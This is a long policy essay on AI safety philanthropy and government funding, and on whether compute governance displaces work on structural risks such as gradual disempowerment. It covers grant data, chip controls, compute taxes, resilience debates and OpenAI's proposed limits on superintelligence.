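Together the 13 funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals include some money twice, because some funders give to each other. Several figures are also guesses. Manifund has cut its 2026 estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million since the summer, and the lower figure comes from hiring materials that Longview has taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that covers all its interests, including animal welfare.

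Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If both documents define technical safety the same way, it accounts for $111 million of the $183 million increase from 2024 to 2025.

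The largest grants of 2026 fit this pattern. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. It gave an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, got $68 million, partly for new programmes on the economics of AI.

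### Sorting grants by title

Coefficient's totals don't separate compute governance from other frontier safety or structural risk. A list of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy made around early 2025 allows a rough split. The rule below uses only each grant's title, so anyone can repeat it:

- compute governance, if the title names chips, computing power or export controls;
- other frontier safety, if it names safety research or training, tests, audits or dangerous capabilities;
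- structural risk, if it names jobs, inequality, democracy, institutions or the concentration of power;
- uncertain, if it names none of these, as with "general support".

The list gives amounts for 24 of the grants. The second row of the table applies the same rule to Coefficient's descriptions of the four 2026 grants above. Coefficient chose those four grants as examples, so they may not be typical.

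| Sample | Total | Compute governance | Other frontier safety | Structural risk | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 grants, about early 2025 | $27.9 million | $0.2 million (1%) | $3.2 million (12%) | none | $24.5 million (88%) |
| Four large grants, 2026 | $308 million | none | $240 million (78%) | none | $68 million (22%) |

Only one grant in the first sample has a title that mentions chips. It provided $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on export controls. No title mentions a structural risk. The closest is that of a $3.6 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on "AI Trends and Impacts", which could include effects on jobs.

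Because the purpose of 88% of the money in the first sample is uncertain, compute governance's share could be anywhere from 1% to 89%. About $16.6 million went to four research groups whose work could include compute, structural risk or both: the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Epoch AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Several contributors to the best-known paper on compute governance worked at GovAI. Open Philanthropy once gave GovAI a separate grant for a "Compute Strategy Workshop", but it also gave $3 million in general support in 2023 and $2.5 million in 2024. General support probably pays for most of GovAI's research on compute, but it would not be labelled as compute funding.

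A funder's rules can show its priorities better than its titles do. Coefficient ran an open call for AI governance work until January 2026, and Granted AI's *Request for Proposals* reproduces the text. The call named compute governance first among its examples of technical work. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". This would have excluded a study of how AI affects wages unless the applicant could link those effects to catastrophic risk.

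Research on gradual disempowerment might have qualified for the call. However, the call's example of an extreme risk was permanent disempowerment or extinction "by misaligned AI", and the process that Kulveit and his co-authors describe doesn't need misaligned AI. The call also invited work on antitrust law, which left some room for structural remedies. Its scope would have excluded most research on work and inequality even if Coefficient had never funded anything on chips. This scope is good evidence of neglect, but it suggests that the cause is a focus on catastrophe, and compute governance is only one product of that focus.

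### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every recipient and amount, so its records are a better guide to how one donor chooses. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million in grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About $29 million of this was for AI and about $2.6 million for biosecurity.

Nearly all the grants are for general support, so their titles say little, and a classification has to rely on what each organisation mainly does. Three recipients work mostly on structural questions:

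- the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, which Jan Kulveit leads, received $706,000;
- the Effective Institutions Project received $378,000;
- the AI & Democracy Foundation received $195,000.

That makes $1.3 million, or 4% of the total. Five other recipients do some structural work: the Center for Humane Technology, Forethought Research, the Plurality Institute, the Meaning Alignment Institute and a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University. Including all their money raises the figure to $2.3 million, or 7%.

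No recipient is named after chips or compute. Five policy groups could plausibly work on them: GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation. Together they received $3.4 million, or 10% of the portfolio. Compute would be only part of their work, so its real share is probably lower. By this count, compute governance and structural risk both received small shares of the money.

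The fund's grant process puts compute governance and work on structural risk in direct competition. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and the donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. But the total was flexible. The fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025, and Tallinn ended up supporting much more, so a dollar for a chip-policy group did not necessarily come from another applicant.

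The 2025 round also had separate groups of evaluators for "fairness" and "freedom". The three fairness evaluators included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who called for equal attention to slow harms in a paper on accumulative risk. They recommended $1.8 million, less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had planned. Their largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, and their second largest was for the AI & Democracy Foundation. The recommendation for Kulveit's group came almost entirely from the freedom evaluators. The track names therefore don't reliably indicate what work the tracks fund, and people chosen for their interest in fairness were willing to support an organisation known for its research on compute.

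### Money for labour, democracy and civil rights

A different group of foundations pays for much of the work that critics of compute governance want. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative by ten foundations that support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*, one aim is for AI to improve people's work instead of simply replacing workers.

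The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. The first grants were much smaller. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $8 million in awards and another $10 million set aside for an open call. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was 20 times as large as those first awards combined.

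About half of the $8 million clearly goes to work on structural risk. The AI Now Institute received $500,000, partly for research on AI's effects on labour and government, and TechEquity received the same amount to press the technology industry to spread prosperity more widely. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence the use of AI. The rest supports journalism, education, civil rights and other work that may help indirectly.

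Some of the coalition's members also give money outside the shared fund. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced one such set of grants. It isn't clear how much of the $500 million the foundations would have spent on similar causes anyway, although they describe it as new investment.

None of Humanity AI's ten founding members is among Manifund's 13 AI safety funders. This weakens the simplest version of the displacement claim. If Coefficient had never funded work on chips, its money would more likely have gone to work on another catastrophic risk than to a union or a civil-rights group. Ford and MacArthur would still have decided separately how much to spend on labour.

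The separation isn't complete. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for meetings at which scientists from different countries discuss AI safety. The first, $300,000 in 2025, came under "Special Initiatives". The second, $150,000 in 2026, came under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so a budget for democracy paid for a discussion of AI safety. Records like this could reveal displacement, but the sum is small, the meetings aren't mainly about compute, and nothing shows that Packard turned down a democracy project to pay for them.

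### Grants for gradual disempowerment and concentrated power

Unlike labour groups, researchers on gradual disempowerment mostly apply to the same donors as researchers on compute. Two new funds cover both kinds of work. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. It supports work on the concentration of power, on AI's gradual effects on human development, and on verifying international agreements, an area where compute controls are prominent. The Transformative AI Fund, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, will pay for technical safety and for governance, including "post-AGI governance", the study of how societies might run themselves after AI can do most human work. Manifund expects the fund to give about $4 million in 2026.

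Another source of money, advertised in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offered grants ranging from under $100,000 to over $1 million for projects on understanding, governing and preparing for AI's effects on society. The advertisement called this an "emerging field", which may help explain why so few large grants exist, since a funder can't give $100 million to a field that consists mainly of small teams.

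The OpenAI Foundation could change these proportions more than any of the others. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund describes its three priority programmes as life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. It treats AI's economic effects as part of resilience but is developing a separate programme for them because of "the scale of the economic transition".

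The new programme could bring large sums to work on jobs. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and OpenAI earns more as companies use more AI. The foundation may be willing to fund retraining but much less willing to fund campaigns to tax AI or slow its adoption. Coefficient said in October 2026 that it would by default donate shares from its investments in AI companies to a malaria charity, to keep a similar conflict from affecting its AI policy funding.

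### Government money

Governments have become large funders of AI safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of 323 events in the field's history, includes about $764 million in itemised grants. It attributes these sums to public bodies:

| Public funder | Itemised amount |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | $74 million |
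| Canada | $36.5 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million |
| Australia | $19.7 million |

The database's compiler is probably wrong to conclude that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, because the database leaves out donors' overall totals. Its itemised grants from all sources come to about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The public sums are still large, and almost all of them belong under other frontier safety. The UK institute also works on society's resilience to AI, so part of its money may support structural work, but the total doesn't show how much.

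The UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, combines public and private money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several of the philanthropies on Manifund's list. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is working with two federal research agencies on AI Forge. The programme offers awards of about $1.5 million for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Neither programme is meant to fund research on jobs or the distribution of power.

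Government support for this work isn't secure either. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, warns that political support for the UK institute has weakened. A government that cut its safety institute wouldn't necessarily move the savings to labour policy.

The way Congress divides the budget makes a direct tradeoff between funding chip export controls and funding job training unlikely. One appropriations subcommittee covers the Commerce Department, which includes both the export-control bureau and CAISI. Another covers the Labor Department, which pays for job training. Each subcommittee has its own spending limit, so more money for export-control officers could more easily come from CAISI, the census or weather forecasting than from job training. Congress could still shift money between the subcommittees, but chip enforcement is a small part of the budgets they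 control.

Retraining programmes help people who lost their jobs for any reason, so their budgets don't show how much governments spend on adapting to AI. Some of the neglect of displaced workers is also older than compute policy. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for Americans who lost their jobs because of imports, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had let it lapse. The first chip controls came three months later, so competition from compute governance can't explain the lapse.

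Staff are harder to separate than budgets because safety institutes, regulators such as the EU's AI Office, and labour departments could all use people who understand both AI models and public policy.

### Whether structural work has shrunk

The available budget data mostly show funding for structural work growing as compute policy grew. If compute governance had taken money from it, some structural budgets might have fallen.

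| Spending | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million (2024) | over $1 billion expected (2026) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: main annual round | $34.3 million (2025) | $63.1 million (2026) |
| The same fund: recommended by fairness evaluators | $1.8 million (2025) | $8.0 million (2026) |
| Humanity AI: pooled grants | none before 2026 | $8 million awarded, $10 million set aside (2026) |

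The fairness evaluators' share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from 5% to 13%, and the dollar amount also grew. Their 2025 choices show, though, that not all of that money goes to work on structural risk. The freedom evaluators recommended even more in 2026, at $31.2 million.

The fund grew because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor in 2026. He is providing $29.0 million, while Tallinn's contribution stayed at about $34 million. In the simple budget model, B rose, so one kind of work could gain money without another losing it. But Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient's two main donors and might otherwise have given the money through Coefficient, so the fund's larger budget may not mean more money for the field.

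*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that itemised grants for governance as a whole rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Governance funding was therefore growing fast before the EU and California adopted their training-compute thresholds. The figures don't separate compute governance from other governance work, so they don't show whether funding for structural work also grew.

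Structural work has very likely lost ground to technical safety, because Coefficient's spending has grown so fast. But nobody has published a yearly total for compute governance, so the ratio Δs/Δc can't be calculated. Manifund's Trace database of AI safety grants might eventually supply that total. For now, Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some of its totals are guesses.

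The table also leaves out older civil rights budgets. Ford, MacArthur and similar foundations supported work on technology and inequality long before Humanity AI, and some of their new AI grants may fund the same work under a different name. If so, the growth in the table could overstate how much structural work has grown.

### Competition for grantmakers and specialists

Staff time may limit these fields more than money does. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that staff time was its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimated that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. Manifund's figures imply that about 140 full-time staff, 75 of them at Coefficient, handle the $1.85 billion that the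 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

A commenter who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why the money wasn't reaching them. The reply was that some groups wanted other donors, some had plans that fell below Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for someone to review their requests. The wait for review supports the claim about staff, but Coefficient also seems to hold money back because it thinks some available projects aren't good enough.

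If a funder is short of grantmakers but not money, its spending records could miss most of the competition between compute and structural work. For example, a grantmaker with 100 hours left in the year might have to choose between investigating a $20 million grant for tracking AI chips and a $500,000 grant for studying how governments become dependent on AI, each of which would take all 100 hours. If she chooses the chip grant, compute work gains $20 million and structural work loses $500,000. The ratio Δs/Δc is then −0.025 in dollars, which looks close to independence, but −1 in hours, which is full displacement.

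The same shortage puts small fields at a disadvantage. In the 2025 letter, Coefficient's chief executive wrote that helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first than expanding an existing one. Structural risk has few large organisations ready to expand, so a grantmaker under pressure to spend quickly has good reason to renew support for an established safety laboratory, even if she thinks structural risk deserves more attention. Coefficient closed its open call on governance partly to free staff to look for important gaps themselves. That could help structural work if they count it as a gap, but it also removed one way for outsiders to propose something Coefficient hadn't thought of.

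Compute governance is one of many areas competing for this time, and the largest grants of 2026 suggest that technical safety is a stronger competitor. AI companies compete for the same people too. The chief executive's letter says that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that Coefficient won't match this. A university or labour institute would find such pay even harder to match.

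Some specialists work on both subjects. Allan Dafoe has written about structural risk and the regulation of frontier models. Tom Davidson, who disputes the theory of gradual disempowerment, was one of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists until he left in 2025. Because so few people can do this work, a new programme on either subject could easily take staff from the other. But a researcher who learns how governments monitor data centres also learns who owns and depends on them, which can help them study concentrated power.

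## Whether compute controls weaken or support institutional remedies

More money and staff could end the competition between compute governance and structural work, but they wouldn't stop a badly designed compute control from doing harm. A control can concentrate power, leave institutions dependent on fewer AI suppliers or expose private information to governments. It can also have the opposite effects. A registry of chips, for example, could help an authoritarian government find its opponents' data centres or help a competition authority identify a monopoly.

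### Who controls the chips

Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main dangers of compute governance. They thought that many organisations still controlled compute in 2024, but a regulator with authority over large amounts of it could concentrate that control. Big companies might capture the regulator and turn it against their competitors, and a government might use it to suppress dissent. A mechanism for switching off chips remotely would also attract hackers.

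Rules can concentrate a market even if nobody abuses them. Suppose a licence costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, security and legal fees. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Requiring the licence only above a high compute threshold postpones the problem. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but smaller companies will reach 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper.

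Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- leave small-scale AI computing and ordinary computers alone;
- build in protections for privacy;
- use compute controls only where a harm is so large that punishing it afterwards wouldn't be enough;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
- write safeguards into law, such as judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

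"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five guardrails for compute controls. The first, excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, is practical because specialised AI chips are rare. The paper estimates that they made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The last, requiring substantive and procedural safeguards, matters most for structural risk, but governments can easily skip it, as the unpublished US framework for access to frontier models shows. None of the guardrails limits how much compute one company may own, so they would restrain a government more than a monopoly.

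One of the paper's more speculative mechanisms would require several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, to consent to a risky training run. This could spread power by preventing any one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it could also concentrate power by letting any one of them block a useful run.

The danger grows as controls become more severe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to jointly halt AI development, including kill switches in data centres, limits on sales of powerful consumer computers, and tracking the location of important researchers. The paper wants governments to have this ability partly because AI itself could concentrate power to an extreme degree. It acknowledges that these measures would greatly expand governments'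 authority, but argues that regulating dangerous AI after someone has built it would take much more invasive measures. That argument supports acting early, but governments could still keep their emergency powers after the emergency ends.

Some supporters of strict compute controls think the controls would spread power. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China regulate AI together. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections, and chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. The writer Scott Alexander defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He expects that without such a deal one company will win the race to build advanced AI, and will then either share power with its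 government or fight it.

Under Plan A, a gradually rising ceiling on capabilities would keep any company from getting far ahead. Smaller powers would receive a share of compute for joining. Developers could keep their finished models private but would have to publish the research behind them, so any company with enough compute could build something similar. Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. If the leader were one of the ten and the others had exactly a quarter each, the leader would have 31% of the group's total. That is far from a monopoly, but two governments might still be able to switch off all ten companies' chips.

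Alexander himself worries that a government could ban new open models but leave out the duty to publish research. Recent American policy gives this worry some support. He says rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to identify their customers, certify those customers' physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips. He cites them to show that chip rules needn't create a surveillance state. But they came with a policy of selling certain chips to China and no plan to share compute with people who can't afford it.

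Compute controls are more likely to support institutional remedies when one law contains both the restriction and the measure that spreads power. They are more likely to conflict with those remedies when a president or minister can impose the restriction alone and a legislature has to pass the power-spreading measure later.

### Public compute

Governments that can restrict access to compute can also use that power to widen it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise compute for researchers or reserve part of the world's existing capacity for poorer countries at a reduced price. They also suggest that groups of countries could build shared data centres, but these would take years to make much difference because they need reliable electricity, water and trained staff as well as chips.

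Governments have mostly tried helping researchers get computing time. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and European researchers can apply for time on shared supercomputers. California is the most useful case here because the law that set its training-compute threshold also created the consortium to plan CalCompute. One statute can evidently restrict some uses of compute and widen access to it, but this law provided for a plan, which doesn't itself give anyone computing time.

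Access to compute also doesn't by itself give people influence over AI. If a public programme rents its chips from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, its spending adds to their revenue, and the AI Now Institute makes the same point about new companies that depend on these firms. A supercomputer for scientists does nothing to improve a warehouse worker's bargaining position. Public compute would help structural work more if governments owned the machines or bought from several suppliers, and if they reserved computing time for people who study hiring software, market power or public administration. Sastry and colleagues make a similar recommendation for safety, proposing that subsidised compute go towards technologies that reduce risk.

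Export controls can work directly against wider access to compute. Officials who worry about smuggling prefer to send chips to countries that can enforce the rules, and those countries tend to be rich. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to countries with weak administrations would hurt poor countries most and deepen the inequality that public compute is supposed to reduce. Exporting countries would ease this conflict if they helped poorer ones inspect their own data centres and so qualify for chips.

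A cap on annual AI chip production would also hurt those with the least access to chips. It would slow AI development, but it would raise prices, and universities and small companies would become unable to afford chips before the largest developers did. To avoid this, the cap would need to reserve a share of chips for public use.

### Taxing compute

Kulveit and his co-authors suggested taxing the revenue AI generates. A tax on compute would be cruder but easier to collect, because officials can count chips and hours. In a 2024 estimate, Sastry and colleagues used a price of about $5.60 an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip. A 5% tax would add 28 cents an hour, so a company that ran 100,000 of these chips all year would pay about $245 million, which a government could spend on retraining or unemployment insurance. The tax office would need to know who owns the chips and how long they run, and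 compute regulators want much of the same information.

A compute tax would be badly aimed, though. A laboratory searching for new medicines would pay as much per hour as an insurer replacing its claims handlers. The tax would also raise less from each task over time. Alexander estimates that the price of a computing operation falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the 28 cents of tax on an hour's work would shrink to about 10 cents after three years, even though the work might replace just as many people. A tax on AI companies' profits would track their earnings more closely, but companies can move profits between countries more easily than they can move data centres.

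Sastry and colleagues note that governments have often preferred to tax or fine harmful activity rather than prevent it, except where nobody could pay for the damage. By this reasoning, a tax is a much better remedy for job losses than for a permanent loss of human influence, because a government can compensate people for lost wages.

A state that relied on a compute tax could afford generous benefits, but according to the theory of gradual disempowerment, it would have less reason to keep paying them. The tax would therefore be safest where people had a firm legal right to the money, or where it provided only a modest share of government revenue.

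### Restriction and resilience

Arvind Narayanan, who gave up the distraction argument, believes that restrictions on powerful AI do harm in another way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), he and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. If so, the effects that deserve most attention include inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open models.

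They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so restrictions need increasingly harsh enforcement. While the restrictions last, fewer companies supply AI, so a single flaw can do more damage, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only the staff of a few companies can study the best models closely, which holds back safety research. A government that relies on restriction also pays less attention to the defences it will need if someone leaks a model.

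The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that wider access helps governments respond to a shock. The group argues that officials trying to cut off terrorists' money quickly would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that most real proposals restrict large companies or rely on treaties, which would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of catastrophe.

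Both sides could be right, depending on the kind of failure. Suppose every AI model has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, and 100 public offices use AI. If they all use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 offices fail together. If ten offices use each of ten independent models, the expected number of failing offices is still one a year, but a year in which all 100 fail is almost impossible. However, the chance that at least one model fails rises to 9.6%. Ten models are therefore better for keeping public services running, but worse if a single failure can cause a disaster, as when someone steals a model that can help design a biological weapon.

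Restriction conflicts with resilience when the danger is that many institutions fail at once, and supports it when a single leak is enough to cause the harm. The effect also depends on the type of restriction. A licensing system directly reduces the number of suppliers. Export controls may eventually increase it, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as Sastry and colleagues observe.

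The dispute affects fewer institutional remedies than it might seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, including the press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and expertise, for example through research funding and transparency rules;
- preparing warning systems and defences against particular risks;
- spreading AI more widely, through competition and open models.

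Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three would help however AI develops, and only the last might make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government could therefore limit training runs and still protect workers' rights, or tax AI companies to support journalism, as they suggest. A review of their essay in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, likewise notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as labour displacement. Even *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that rejects their main premise, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

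In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, the two now describe chip export controls as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. They argue that such controls do little against misuse, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They object most strongly to measures that restrict people who have done no harm, rest on predicted dangers and bypass the normal legislative process.

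Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. It takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at providing, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company's products. On this account, institutional work would struggle even if no one had proposed training-compute thresholds. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will end up resorting to harsher restrictions. If they are right, neglecting institutions leads to more compute control, the reverse of the usual complaint that compute control leads to neglect of institutions.

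### Using the time that controls buy

Controls and institutional remedies could also work in sequence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on training and release act on the first two steps. "Adaptation" acts on the other three, where a society can avoid a harmful use, defend itself to reduce the damage, or remedy the damage afterwards.

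Controls on AI development weaken as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in compute, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds that cheaper AI development is harder for regulators to detect and stop.

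If costs always fell tenfold in two years, a model that now costs C would come within reach of someone with a budget of B after t years, where

t = 2 × log₁₀(C/B)

A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. A rule that could stop only developers who spend more than $10 million would therefore delay the model's spread by about four years. One company's offer is weak evidence for a general rate, and the formula holds only if nobody releases or steals the model first. Once a model is public, other people can use it without training anything, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of only months.

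Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to three dangers, one of which is structural. In the structural one, institutions hand important decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people, without anyone intending harm, until nobody can oversee those decisions effectively. The table applies their suggestions to a tax authority that wants to replace its inspectors with AI.

| Step | Suggestion in the framework | What a tax authority might do |
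|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Limit automation of high-stakes work until systems have proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines | Keep AI from deciding fraud cases until it has passed a public trial |
| Defend | Require human oversight, audit decisions and protect whistleblowers | Have an inspector review every penalty, and recheck a random sample |
| Remedy | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles and share reports of incidents | Suspend the system, repay taxpayers and return the work to staff |

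The authority can return the work to staff only if it still employs people who know how to do it. Slower AI development would help if the authority used the time to keep and train inspectors, but not if it stopped hiring because it expected better software soon. Compensation has a similar weakness. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more money than they used to earn, but on Kulveit's theory, they would still lose the influence that came from being needed.

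Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major labour-market disruption could cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Suppose reforming unemployment insurance takes six years and a compute control holds off the disruption for four. If the government starts the reform at once, people go without protection for two years. If it waits three years because the control seems to be working, the gap grows to five. Delay supports institutional remedies only if governments don't treat it as a substitute for them, and the carbon-tax experiments suggest that some people would.

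Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, two of the paper's five authors, are leading writers on compute governance. Both helped write the paper by Sastry and colleagues, and Heim co-wrote the defence of training-compute thresholds. Their co-authorship here shows that prominent supporters of compute controls consider them insufficient and want governments and donors to fund adaptation. It doesn't show how they divided their own time, or whether officials who adopted their ideas about compute also adopted their ideas about adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues worried mainly that readers would see the paper as a reason to give controls less weight.

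They also cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation and most of the rest to cutting emissions. A comparable figure for AI would help measure how seriously governments and donors take this advice.

A control could itself push governments to use the time well. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", a public authority that would buy most of the world's advanced AI chips at market prices and then sell or lease them gradually. The reserve might review the evidence every six months and, if AI were advancing too fast for society to adapt, deliver only half of each order until the next review. It could also name measures of safety and social resilience, such as whether displaced workers had adequate insurance, for developers and governments to improve before it released more chips. No other compute control in the paper links the pace of AI so closely to the state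 of institutions, but the reserve would also have enormous power over the economy.

Other plans specify less about how to use the time. Alexander says that Plan A would spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade, which would give people time to debate and campaign for institutions such as a universal basic income. The list by Barnett and colleagues has six groups of measures for tracking and restricting AI but none for preparing workplaces or governments for the end of a halt, which is a reasonable omission in a paper about technical requirements. A government that adopted only the listed measures could still be no better prepared when the halt ended, and the same is true of a temporary version of Krueger's treaty.

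### The limits OpenAI's leaders proposed

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called on leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the aim in terms that writers on gradual disempowerment could accept, including individual agency and humanity's control over its own future. Altman and Brockman concede that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

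The limits could be on something other than compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity and training compute are both properties of the model, and neither measures how many employers use it. A limit on either would gain time by slowing the most advanced developers.

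The proposal is clearer about what developers should do with that time than about what governments should do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. According to Faisal, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew, and as people became more capable. A developer could meet the safeguard conditions without any change in labour law, taxation or the ownership of AI. The condition about human capabilities is closer to a structural remedy, but people who become more capable could still lose their jobs to cheaper AI.

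OpenAI does mention the concentration of power, and says commercial competition helps prevent it. Competition may well stop one company from dominating, but in Kulveit's theory it also drives employers to replace their staff. More competition could therefore reduce one structural risk while increasing another.

Companies have a reason to leave institutional conditions out of an agreement among themselves, since few would accept a limit that lasted until a legislature passed a reform. If governments turned the proposal into law, they could add their own conditions, such as an independent assessment of how well public services and labour markets were coping.

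### Compute records as a measure of AI's spread

Kulveit and his co-authors wanted governments to track how much influence people still have, and compute rules could produce some of the data. Bernardi and colleagues recommend collecting information before a developer trains a model, before its release and while people are using it. Different records would answer different questions:

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
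|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Where new capabilities are likely to appear | Who uses the finished model |
| Chip registry | Which companies and countries own computing capacity | What the chips are doing |
| Cloud companies' customer accounts | Who rents large amounts of compute | Firms that buy AI as a service |
| AI companies' usage totals by industry | Where AI is taking on more work | Open models that firms run themselves |

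The gap in the customer accounts is especially important for structural risk. An insurer that automates its claims may pay an AI company for each request instead of renting chips, in which case the cloud company's records will name the AI company as the customer. Officials would need the AI company's own figures to learn about the insurer's use. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring companies that deploy advanced AI to report their total usage, which would fill much of this gap if the reports broke usage down by industry.

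Those totals would still need careful interpretation. If an industry uses U operations in a year and each task takes k operations, AI performs N tasks, where

N = U/k

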